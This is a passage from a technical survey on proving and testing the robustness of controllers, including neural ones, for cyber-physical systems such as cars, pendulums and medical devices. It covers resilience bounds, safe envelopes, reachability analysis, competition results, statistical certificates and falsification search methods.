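where the first term is the undisturbed run and the second is the accumulated effect of the disturbance. Das and colleagues show that this effect is at most A_J(t)ε, where A_J(t) is a matrix they calculate from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A. In the small system, A_J(t) = 1 − e^{−t}, so x(t) never strays further than (1 − e^{−t})ε from e^{−t}. At time 3 the highest possible position is 0.050 + 0.950ε, and the exact resilience is about 0.0528.

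The second step uses the Lipschitz continuity of the robustness value ρ, which means that ρ changes by at most a constant times the change in the signal. This holds because ρ consists of nested minima and maxima of margins, and taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges a difference. For any ω between −ε and ε, consider the curve obtained by adding A_J(t)ω to the undisturbed run. If ω changes by h, the curve's robustness value changes by at most L·h, where L is a constant that depends on the formula and on A_J. In the small system, L is about 1.

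The third step is scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many conditions with a finite sample. Das and colleagues sample ω densely enough that every value in the range lies within h of a sampled one, and compute ρ for the curve at each sampled value. If the lowest ρ is greater than L·h, ρ is also positive for all the values in between. The largest ε that passes this test is a lower bound on the resilience. In the small system, a single sample at ω = 0 has ρ = 0.0502, which certifies an ε of 0.050. Ten evenly spaced samples raise the certified ε to 0.0526, close to the exact value of 0.0528.

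The third step has a weakness. Each sampled curve keeps ω fixed, but a real disturbance can move the system from one curve to another. This does not matter for "always stay within these limits", because every point on the real path lies on some curve that stays within the limits. The step is more doubtful for "eventually reach the target". Suppose the lower curves pass through the target late and the higher ones pass through it early. A path that is low early and high late could then miss the target both times, even though every curve reaches it.

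Their vehicle case uses only the "always" operator. An autonomous car and a fire truck approach a right-angled intersection and must stay at least 3 metres apart for 10 seconds. The disturbance is added to the car's velocity, and the method gives a resilience of at least 2.0871 metres per second. In the driving simulator CARLA, the car avoided the truck under a disturbance within this bound and collided with it under a disturbance of 3 metres per second. These results do not show whether the car would keep its distance under disturbances between 2.09 and 3 metres per second. The proof applies to a linear approximation of the car around its planned path, so it does not strictly cover the car in the simulator.

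### Why tolerance is not a single number

If no push in a run exceeds 0.01, none exceeds 0.02 either. The set of possible runs therefore grows with ε, and a requirement that holds for one ε also holds for every smaller one, so a single threshold describes resilience completely.

Parameter settings are not nested in this way. The runs with weak steering do not include the runs with slightly less weak steering, so a pass at one setting implies nothing about another. In the example of the car and the obstacle, the safe constant winds were from −1 to 1 and from −5 to −3. If ε instead limits the strength of the wind, the resilience is 1, which does not reflect the second interval. Any ε large enough to include a wind of −4 also includes −2, which drives the car into the obstacle.

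Two settings with the same resilience can also differ greatly in which parameter changes they survive. In the lane example, the resilience is 0.023 at both the nominal steering strength b = 1 and b = 2, because the distance from the middle shrinks at the same rate. From b = 1, the steering strength can fall by only 8% but can more than double, while from b = 2 it can fall by over half but rise by only 4%.

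An engineer who has the equations can use a resilience to calculate a cautious limit on how much steering strength the car can lose. If the steering strength falls by Δb, the effect is the same as a push of 0.8·Δb·x. The distance x never exceeds 1, so the push stays below 0.023 whenever Δb is below about 0.029. This guarantees that the car can lose 2.9% of its steering strength, although the car can actually lose 8%. The guarantee is cautious because resilience allows for a full-strength push at every step, while the push from weak steering shrinks as the car nears the middle.

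When the only parameter, δ, is the maximum size of a disturbance that may change at every step, the tolerance is the interval from 0 to the resilience.

### Safe envelopes for machines with finitely many states

The envelopes that Meira-Góes and colleagues compute for discrete systems are also nested, but a single number cannot describe them. A set d of extra transitions in the environment E is harmless if the controller C still guarantees the safety property P, written E_d/C ⊨ P. Extra transitions can only add behaviour, so every subset of a harmless set is also harmless. There can be several maximal harmless sets, so the safety envelope lists them all. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses the same definition.

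Checking every possible set of transitions would take far too long, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead add all possible transitions at once, then work out which ones to remove so that the machine can never reach an error state. This still takes exponential time in the worst case. For the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, with 5 environment states and 21 machine states, the calculation took 4.9 seconds with a shortcut that skips redundant cases, but had not finished after five minutes without it. The largest model, a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, had 105 machine states and took 1.9 seconds with the shortcut.

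Engineers can use an envelope to see exactly which deviations are dangerous. On the Therac-25, a nurse could select the electron beam, press the "up" key, change the selection to X-ray and fire before the flattener had rotated into place. An X-ray without the flattener delivers an overdose. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the model so that the keyboard stayed locked until the turntable had finished rotating, its envelope matched that of the safer Therac-20. The pump could not withstand any deviation in which someone unplugs it unexpectedly.

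### Enclosing every run of a neural controller

Neither the resilience calculations nor the envelopes deal with a neural network. Researchers who want a proof for a neural controller mostly use reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. One step of the loop is g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f gives the next state and π is the controller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one widely used verifier, explains that the exact set of next states is generally too hard to compute, so the verifier computes a larger set of simple shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain them all. It then repeats the step from that set.

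If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run from the starting set is unsafe. No number of simulations can establish this, because the starting set contains infinitely many states. If one of the sets contains an unsafe state, there may be a real violation, or the set may include states the system can't reach.

The lane example shows how quickly the sets can become too large. Suppose the car starts somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. One step takes it from x to 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x, so the true range is 0.36 to 0.44. A verifier that bounds the drift and the steering separately finds that 1.2x is between 1.08 and 1.32 and −0.8x is between −0.88 and −0.72. Adding these gives a range of 0.20 to 0.60, which is five times too wide because it combines the drift of a car at 1.1 with the steering of a car at 0.9. The error grows at each step, and by step 3 the computed range is −0.74 to 0.86, while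 the true range is 0.058 to 0.070. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the car meets the requirement, even though it does so from every starting point.

Better methods track how the quantities depend on one another. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares simple interval calculation with a symbolic version that expresses linear bounds in terms of the starting state and carries them from one step to the next. In the lane example, such bounds would preserve the relation x′ = 0.4x, and therefore the exact range. Another remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this curse of dimensionality the main drawback of reachability analysis, and tries to reduce it by also working backwards from the states of interest.

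Reachability analysis can also prove part of a tolerance. If the verifier treats a parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, and allows it a range of starting values, a successful proof covers every setting in that range.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual friendly competition shows what such proofs can achieve. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four tools in the competition's section for neural controllers: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks were the same as the year before. Each gives the equations of a system, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement. The best results were as follows.

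| Benchmark | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | Proved for slow initial descents, violated for faster ones |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Proved for one controller, violated by the other |
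| Airplane | 12 | Violated |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | Proved for both controllers |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unsolved |

Ten of the 12 therefore received a definite answer, although for the aircraft the tools considered only fixed pilot strategies rather than every acceleration the pilot may choose. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Neural motion planners can have millions of neurons, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) says that verifying them directly is intractable.

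The two hard cases had only four state variables each, so size was not the main obstacle. In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement for the failure. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded after each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

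Whether a proof succeeds depends as much on the tool as on the controller. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

Finding a violation was usually much quicker. CROWN-Reach took 6 seconds to find one for the airplane, which has as many state variables as the quadrotor. CORA begins most benchmarks by simulating random runs and attempts a proof only if none of them fails. It checks any failed run by reachability analysis, because rounding and other numerical errors in a simulation could produce a false violation.

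The cruise-control proof is narrow. The car ahead starts at about 32 metres per second and brakes in one prescribed way, the following car starts at about 30, and the gap starts between 79 and 100 metres. The proof covers every start within these limits, but only for the next 5 seconds and for one set of vehicle equations. A proof of tolerance would also have to cover ranges for the quantities that Zhang and colleagues vary, such as the mass of the car, and each added range makes the sets harder to keep small.

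Proofs also depend on details of the model. In the pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant between updates. Three of the four tools proved that this system meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can handle only a controller that updates continuously, and with such a controller it found a run that fails. In the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach treated a small error in the acceleration as an unknown constant. Its proof therefore has the form of a tolerance result and does not cover an error that changes during the run.

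### Access to the model

The methods need different kinds of access to the system, and this often decides which one an engineer can use.

| Method | What may change | What the analyst needs | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance falsification | Parameters that stay constant during a run | A simulator with adjustable parameters | One setting lies outside the tolerance |
| Resilience | A disturbance at every moment | The equations of the controlled system | The requirement holds for every disturbance up to the bound |
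| Safe envelopes | The environment's transitions | A complete finite model | The full list of largest harmless deviations |
| Reachability analysis | Starting states, and any quantity with a stated range | The equations and the network's weights | Every run within the ranges meets the requirement for a fixed time |

CarRun shows why Zhang and colleagues chose to search. Its controller is smaller than the docking network, so the competition's tools could handle the network itself. But its runs can be as long as those in the cart-pole benchmark, and someone would first have to replace the physics engine with equations. The proof would then hold only for those equations, whereas a search can use the simulator as it is.

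## Whether every run or only most runs must satisfy the requirement

Zhang and colleagues require strict satisfaction, which means that no possible run may have a negative ρ, just as a reachability proof covers every run. They argue that a safety requirement should hold even in the worst case, however unlikely. This makes sense for a controller that will drive many cars for many years. A controller that fails once in 100,000 trips will probably look perfect in testing, but a fleet making a million trips a day would have about ten failures daily.

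### Noise without a limit

Strict satisfaction is difficult when the randomness in a system has no upper limit. Suppose the car in the constructed example, with nominal drift and steering, also receives a random sideways push w at every step, so that x′ = 0.4x + w. The push has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 metres. The position at step 3 is 0.064 + 0.16w₀ + 0.4w₁ + w₂, which has a standard deviation of about 0.0109. The limit of 0.1 is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, so about 1 run in 2,100 violates the requirement.

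Under the strict reading, one possible violation is as bad as failing every time. A Gaussian push can exceed any given size, so some possible run always violates the requirement. No controller can prevent this, because w₂ arrives too late for any command to correct it before step 3. The strict tolerance is therefore empty for every controller, even if the typical push shrinks to a thousandth of a millimetre. The definition then cannot be used to separate good controllers from bad ones, and whether a simulation search finds a violation depends largely on the number of runs.

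One remedy is to cut the noise off at some maximum size, since real gusts have limited strength. The result then depends on the cut-off. The car withstands any sequence of pushes up to about 0.023 metres, so every run satisfies the requirement if the noise stops at two standard deviations, but some runs fail if it stops at three. Few engineers have enough data on rare gusts to choose between these cut-offs. Judging the car by the 0.023-metre limit also overstates the risk in ordinary runs. About 1 push in 48 exceeds that limit, but only 1 run in 2,100 fails, because most large pushes come at a harmless moment or in a harmless direction.

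### Allowing a small probability of violation

Another remedy is to accept a small probability of violation, p. The probabilistic tolerance is then

Δ_p = {δ : P(ρ(φ, s_σ, 0) < 0) ≤ p},

where σ is a random run of M^δ‖π. Zhang and colleagues mention relaxations of this kind but leave them to future work. The probability here concerns the runs at one fixed setting, not the settings themselves.

For the car with Gaussian pushes, and with only the steering strength b varying, the tolerance is as follows.

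| Permitted probability of violation | Tolerated steering strength | Largest tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.957 to 2.043 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 0.974 to 2.026 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.994 to 2.006 | 0.6% |
| 0 | none | none |

Without noise, the car could lose 8% of its steering strength. The definition now gives a useful answer, although the choice of p matters a good deal. The length of a run also matters. If 1% of runs fail, a car that makes 100 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

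The analyst also needs an accurate estimate of the noise. If the true standard deviation of the pushes is 0.012 rather than 0.01, the nominal car fails about once in 340 runs instead of once in 2,100.

### Measuring how bad the worst runs are

A probability of violation treats a car that strays a millimetre over the limit like one that leaves the road. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, instead apply risk measures from finance to the robustness value ρ. In terms of ρ, the value-at-risk at 5% is the margin that all but the worst 5% of runs reach. The conditional value-at-risk is the average margin within that worst 5%. (Finance counts losses, so the published formulas use −ρ.)

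For the nominal car with Gaussian pushes, the 5% value-at-risk is a margin of about 0.018, and the average over the worst 5% of runs is about 0.014, both well above zero. The average over the worst 0.1% is about −0.0007, so some runs do violate the requirement. A positive average over the worst 5% implies that at most 5% of runs violate it, which makes this test stricter than a 5% probability threshold. The test still permits violations, and its result can depend on the units of ρ.

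Averaging the margin over all runs would be a poor substitute. Suppose one controller has a margin of 1 in 90% of runs and −0.1 in the rest, while another always has a margin of 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.89, even though it fails in 10% of runs and the second never fails. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a policy with large margins and occasional violations can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

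Cleaveland and colleagues also bound how much the risk can rise when the system changes, which they call the risk verification gap. The bound depends on how far the runs of the changed system can move from those of the nominal one. Their test cases were a small racing car that steers through a hallway using a laser scanner and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The controllers for both were trained by reinforcement learning in simplified models. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) estimates the same kind of risk for four neural lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA.

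Risk measures can also apply to the parameters instead of the runs. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*, object that in worst-case design very rare parameter combinations can determine the whole controller. They instead minimise the conditional value-at-risk over random parameter settings. On a mechanical system, this greatly improved overall performance but worsened behaviour in very rare cases. Unlike the definition of tolerance, the method needs a probability for every δ.

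### How many clean runs are enough

For a black-box controller, an analyst has to estimate the probability of violation from runs. Suppose the true probability at some setting is q. If the runs are independent, the chance that N of them all succeed is (1 − q)ᴺ. This chance falls below α once q exceeds

1 − α^(1/N).

After N runs without a violation, the analyst can state with confidence 1 − α that the probability q of a run violating the requirement is at most 1 − α^(1/N). At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 59 clean runs are enough to certify that at most 5% of runs violate it. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and 0.1% takes 2,995. A limit of p takes roughly 3/p clean runs, so a limit of one violation in a million runs takes about three million.

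"95% confidence" describes the test rather than the controller. A controller that violates the requirement in more than 5% of runs has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. The analyst must fix the number of runs in advance, because restarting the count after each failure will eventually produce 59 clean runs from almost any controller. The test can allow one failure, but it then needs 93 runs instead of 59.

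The runs must also be drawn at random from the conditions the certificate is meant to cover. Runs chosen by an optimiser do not meet this requirement, because it uses earlier results to pick starting points or disturbances that look likely to cause violations. An effective optimiser finds far more violations than ordinary use would produce, while one that gets stuck may return 299 clean runs that are nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Trying 299 different settings once each has a similar defect, since it provides only one run's evidence about each setting. An analyst can, however, use an optimiser to choose a setting and then make fresh random runs there.

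### Certificates for many settings

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of bound to controllers that a customer buys without seeing inside them. It counts an episode as a failure if the controller misses its goal or if the total safety cost exceeds a budget. The goal condition is needed because a controller that ended every episode immediately would have a perfect safety record. Conversely, one controller for a simulated walking robot missed its goal in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

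The budget in these experiments was 100, so success is a weaker condition than an STL requirement to always stay in a safe region. The statistics would work the same way if failure were defined as negative ρ.

GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound for k failures in N episodes. The bound is the value of q at which k or fewer failures would have probability α, and for k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. They draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode so that the episodes are independent. A setting passes if the bound is at most 5%.

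Testing many settings requires a statistical correction. If each of nine certificates has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 61% when the errors are independent, and can be higher otherwise. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of settings. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence in all nine certificates together, so the permitted error for each one, α, is 0.10/9, or about 0.011.

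The correction requires fewer extra runs than it seems to, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For one of Zhang and colleagues' 20 × 20 grids, certifying every cell centre at 1% with 95% overall confidence would take 895 clean runs per cell instead of 299, for a total of 358,000.

*CORE-RL* comes close to measuring probabilistic tolerance in one experiment, which multiplied the mass and friction of a simulated car by 0.75, 1 or 1.25 and ran 10,000 episodes at each of the nine combinations. A controller trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed in about 20% of episodes at the nominal setting and in 18–22% across the grid. Higher friction raised the failure rate slightly, and mass had little effect. The failure rate is therefore insensitive to these changes, but the controller's probabilistic tolerance at 5% contains none of the nine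 points, because it fails too often even at the nominal setting.

A controller trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for safety cost, did much better. The next table gives its results in three tasks. Noise levels are relative to each quantity's range.

| Task and change | Observed failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, nominal | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Car, mass and friction grid | 4.6–5.3% | 5.1–5.8% | Fail at all nine points |
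| Car, commands delayed by 2 or 5 steps | 4.0–4.2% | 4.5–4.7% | Pass at all six settings |
| Point robot, nominal | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Point robot, Gaussian action noise of 0.10 | 3.0% | 3.4% | Pass |
| Point robot, the same noise on actions and sensors | 68% | 69% | Fail |
| Walking robot, nominal | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Walking robot, Gaussian action noise of 0.05 | 13% | 14% | Fail |

The point robot has the clearest region of tolerance, since it tolerates noisy actions alone but not noisy actions and noisy sensors together. The walking robot has the lowest nominal failure rate of the three, but it loses its certificate at the first increment of action noise.

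The paper's main text calls the car's controller unreliable under delays, but its detailed results certify 7 of the 12 settings with a delay and none of the three without one. It would be odd if late commands made a car safer, and the failure rates differ by only about half a percentage point. Failing certification does not show that the true failure rate is above 5%. At eight of the nine points on the mass and friction grid, the observed rate was below 5%, and only the allowance for chance pushed the upper bound above 5%. Running more episodes might well have certified most of the grid.

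GS and colleagues trained one controller per algorithm and task, from a single random seed, so their results are about those particular controllers rather than PPO or TRPO-Lagrangian in general.

### Estimating how much of a region fails

A grid leaves gaps between its points. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, try to fill them with a statistical model. They were troubled that ordinary search methods permit no conclusion when they find nothing, which keeps such methods out of certification. Their algorithm searches a box of inputs x, which may include starting conditions, disturbances and constant parameters, and estimates how much of the box leads to violations. It works as follows:

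1. Simulate some points in the box, choosing part of them where a violation seems likely.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that predicts ρ at untested points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
3. Label the box "satisfying" if even its lowest plausible ρ is above zero, or "violating" if even its highest is below zero.
4. Otherwise cut the box into smaller ones and repeat the procedure in each.

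The algorithm keeps sampling the labelled boxes and withdraws a label if later runs contradict it. It stops when the budget runs out, or when every remaining box is either labelled or too small to cut. It outputs the violating volume, which is the share of the original box that violates the requirement. For the noise-free car with b between 0.5 and 1.5, that share would be 42%, since the car fails whenever b is below 0.92. Because each box has its own model, the algorithm can also find a tolerance that consists of separate pieces.

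The violating volume is a probability only if every input in the box is equally likely. Part-X also assumes that ρ varies smoothly within each region and that the same input always gives the same run, so it does not directly suit a simulator with random noise.

Part-X was the only method in the 2026 falsification competition to supply bounds of this kind. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reuses its figures from 2025 because the benchmarks had not changed. Part-X could run up to 2,000 simulations per attempt. These are some of its results for inputs whose shape each team could choose.

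| Requirement | Attempts that found a violation | Violating volume, 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 of 10 | 9.5–18% |
| Last two of five cars stay within 40 of each other for 100 s | 10 of 10 | 27–83% |
| Car speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 10 of 10 | 0–0.07% |
| Fourth gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 s | 3 of 10 | 0–0.0036% |
| Neighbouring cars in a line of five stay over 7.5 apart for 50 s | 9 of 10 | 0–0% |
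| Last two of five cars repeatedly keep a gap of 8 for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 0–0% |

The last two rows show that an interval of exactly zero does not guarantee safety. In the fifth row, Part-X found violations in nine attempts but still estimated the violating volume as zero. In the sixth, it found none, but other tools in the competition did. Teams could describe the inputs differently, which may partly explain the disagreement in the sixth row but cannot explain the result in the fifth. The most likely reason is that the violating regions are tiny and the Gaussian process smooths over them. Khandait and colleagues report the bounds but do not analyse them in depth.

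### When the deployed system differs from the simulator

All of these estimates describe the system that produced the runs. If that system is a simulator, the estimates may not hold for the real system because of the reality gap. Conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to give a guarantee about the next prediction, can allow for some difference between the simulator and the real system.

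Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use it to monitor a running system. A model predicts the rest of the run, and they compute ρ from that prediction. On K earlier runs from the simulator, they record how much the predicted ρ exceeded the true one. With K = 2,000 and a target of 80%, they sort these errors and take the 1,601st smallest, C. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, there is at least an 80% probability that its true ρ is no lower than the predicted value minus C.

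The method can be corrected for a deployed system that differs from the one used for calibration, if their distributions of runs differ by at most ε. One measure of this difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For ε = 0.142, the correction replaces the 1,601st smallest error with the 1,885th, which gives a more cautious bound on ρ. In a test on the altitude of a simulated F-16, the random noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment, and only the corrected method reached the 80% target.

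The correction caps the guarantee at 1 − ε, however much simulated data is collected. If ε is 0.142, up to 14.2% of deployed runs could be unlike anything in the simulator, so the guarantee cannot exceed 85.8%. A 95% guarantee requires an ε below 0.05, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly.

This distance can also be large when the deviation is small. In the lane example with Gaussian pushes, a 1% loss of steering strength moves the average position at step 1 from 0.400 to 0.408. That shift alone makes the total variation between the two sets of runs at least 0.31, although the car still meets the requirement in more than 99% of runs. The F-16 test used the distance between the prediction errors, which can be much smaller.

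*pacSTL* (2025) uses data to estimate the set of states the system may occupy at each moment, instead of predicting a single state. It finds the lowest and highest margin within each set and combines these into an interval that contains ρ with a stated probability.

Data from the deployed system can replace the assumed ε. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) learn STL formulas that classify runs. They estimate how much more or less likely each kind of run is in deployment than in training, and weight the calibration runs accordingly. This requires a small set of runs from the deployed system, which an engineer may not have when deciding whether a controller is safe enough to deploy.

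## Falsification: searching for a run that breaks the requirement

An analyst who wants to know whether a violation exists, rather than how often one occurs, does not need to draw runs at random. Falsification uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one, and stops at the first run with a negative robustness value ρ. The search varies the starting state and outside inputs, such as a driver's use of the pedals or a series of gusts, while the system's parameters stay fixed at one setting δ, nominal or not.

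The constructed lane example shows how ρ guides such a search. Suppose that drift and steering are nominal and each step brings a push of up to 0.03 metres in either direction. Pushes of this size can break the requirement only at step 3, and only the first three pushes affect the position there. Without pushes, ρ is 0.036. Raising the first push to 0.03 lowers ρ to 0.031, raising the second as well lowers it to 0.019, and raising all three gives −0.011, a violation. This takes four simulations. A true-or-false verdict would have been "satisfied" for the first three, so it would not have shown that the runs were getting closer to a violation.

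Random pushes in the same range break the requirement in about 1.5% of runs, or once in 66. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) uses this percentage to measure the difficulty of some falsification problems. Random sampling is still practical at this rate, but many requirements are far harder to break.

### From signals to a list of numbers

A throttle input has a value at every instant, and no optimiser can search over all possible curves. Most tools therefore choose values only at a few moments, called control points, and fill in the rest by interpolation. The input may hold each value until the next control point, which gives steps, or pass smoothly from one value to the next. A candidate run is then a finite vector z of starting values and control-point values, and falsification becomes the problem

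minimise ρ(φ, s_z, 0) over all permitted z,

where s_z is the signal that the simulator produces from z. Any z with a negative ρ is a counterexample, so the search can stop before it reaches the minimum.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues apply falsification to the car with automatic transmission, which must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The car starts from rest and each simulation lasts 50 seconds. Seven evenly spaced control points set the throttle, between 0 and 100, and three set the brake, between 0 and 325, so the search has 10 dimensions. The near miss and the violation mentioned earlier can each be written as a vector of these 10 values.

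| Throttle values | Brake values | Peak speed in the window | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | 0.42 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 120.2 | −0.21 |

The third throttle value applies at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. In the first run, the throttle is therefore closing during the last three seconds of the window, which lowers the car's speed just enough to keep it within the limit.

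Testing only five values in each dimension would take 5¹⁰ simulations, almost 10 million. Khandait and colleagues report competition results in which random sampling never broke this speed limit in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. A violation needs almost full throttle and no braking for nearly the whole 20 seconds, so the violating vectors occupy one small corner of the search space.

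The shape of the input also determines which violations a search can find. Another requirement for the same car is that first gear, once engaged, must hold for 2.5 seconds. An optimiser in the toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo found no violation in ten attempts with smoothly interpolated inputs, but with step inputs it found one in all ten attempts, after 10 simulations on average. Presumably the smooth inputs could rarely produce the abrupt pedal changes that make the gearbox leave first gear too early.

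### Why ρ is hard to minimise

Because ρ consists of nested minima and maxima, it usually depends on one signal at one moment, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the critical time. In both runs in the table, the critical time is 20 seconds, and nothing the driver does afterwards changes ρ. As the search alters the input, ρ may start to depend on another moment or another part of the formula, and its slope then changes abruptly. ρ can also have local minima, where every small change to the input raises ρ even though a violation exists elsewhere.

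Discrete signals add plateaus to ρ. The selected gear can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so ρ for a gear requirement takes only fixed values, such as 0.5, and most small changes to the throttle don't affect it. On a plateau, ρ is no more useful for guiding the search than a pass/fail verdict.

Another difficulty, the scale problem, arises when signals have different scales. One requirement for the transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, the car must reach 35 within 4 seconds without the engine reaching 3,000 rpm in the full 30. ρ is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first 4 seconds. If the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the car reaches 30, the two numbers are 1,000 and 5. ρ is then 1,000, and the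 car's speed doesn't affect it until the engine's peak is within 5 rpm of the limit. A search guided by ρ will at first learn only to keep the engine speed down, which makes it harder to reach 35 in time.

### How the main search methods respond

Evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES keep a population of candidate vectors and draw new ones near those with the lowest ρ. Simulated annealing changes one candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it leave a local minimum. Neither method uses the slope of ρ, so abrupt changes in ρ do little harm, but both may need hundreds of simulations. ATheNA, a tool based on annealing, lets an engineer combine ρ with a handwritten score. For the speed limit of 120, its developers wrote a score that rewarded a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and light braking in the first 25. The score was sensible, but ATheNA never broke the requirement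 in the 2026 competition.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of ρ to the runs so far, as Part-X does, and then simulates a vector whose ρ is likely to be low or is very uncertain. The Ψ-TaLiRo optimiser that failed on first gear with smooth inputs works this way. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) object that these models scale poorly to many dimensions and learn only how the input vector relates to ρ, not how the system moves.

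A surrogate model, a fast imitation of the simulator learned from a few runs, uses the whole trajectory. The tool searches the surrogate for a violation and then runs the same input in the real simulator. If the violation turns out to be spurious, the new run joins the training data and the cycle repeats. Three tools show how different the surrogates can be:

- FReaK transforms the measured quantities so that linear equations can approximate their motion. As Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, describe, it then computes which states the linear model can reach and uses an exact solver to find the trajectory with the lowest ρ among them.
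- FlexiFal, the tool of Kundu, Gon and Ray, uses either a neural network or a decision tree. A branch of the tree that ends in a negative ρ is a readable list of conditions on the input.
- FalConN, by Kötz and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict the rate of change of the state, converts the network into an explicit formula, and uses optimal control to steer the formula towards a violation. In one case the formula predicted a ρ of −2.13, and the real system gave −2.01.

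ForeSee avoids the scale problem by computing a numerical margin for only some parts of the formula and a true-or-false verdict for the others, so it never compares engine speed with car speed. A tree search over the formula's structure chooses which parts to treat numerically, and CMA-ES handles the numerical optimization. ForeSee needed moderately fewer simulations than random sampling. On the engine-speed requirement above, it needed 108 on average with step inputs, against 157. On two variants with longer windows for the speed limit, it needed 252 against 472 and 149 against 327.

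Reinforcement learning can also serve as the search method. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a tester that chooses the throttle and brake at each step based on how the car is responding, whereas the other methods fix the entire input before the run. The tester's reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current margin, so it rises as the margin shrinks and turns positive once the car violates the requirement. On one speed limit, the better of two learning algorithms succeeded in all 20 attempts, each with at most 200 simulations, while simulated annealing and a second standard optimiser never succeeded. On a gear requirement, the same algorithm succeeded in only 10% of attempts and the second optimiser in 85%. Akazaki and colleagues attribute this to the discrete signal and the algorithm's tendency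 to choose extreme pedal positions.

Some violations are rare because two unlikely things must coincide. If 1 input in 100 brings a lorry close to a certain spot, and 1 in 100 of those also lines up its trailer, random sampling needs about 10,000 simulations to find a violation. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on pairs of inputs and trajectories. They then multiply the probability of each pair by e^(βS), where S is a learned score for how close the pair is to a violation and β sets the strength of the effect. If this made violating pairs 1,000 times as likely relative to the rest, a 1-in-10,000 event would become about 1 in 11. They prove that violations become more frequent as long as violating pairs tend to score higher than others, but such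 a score is difficult to learn before any violation has been found.

### The 2026 competition

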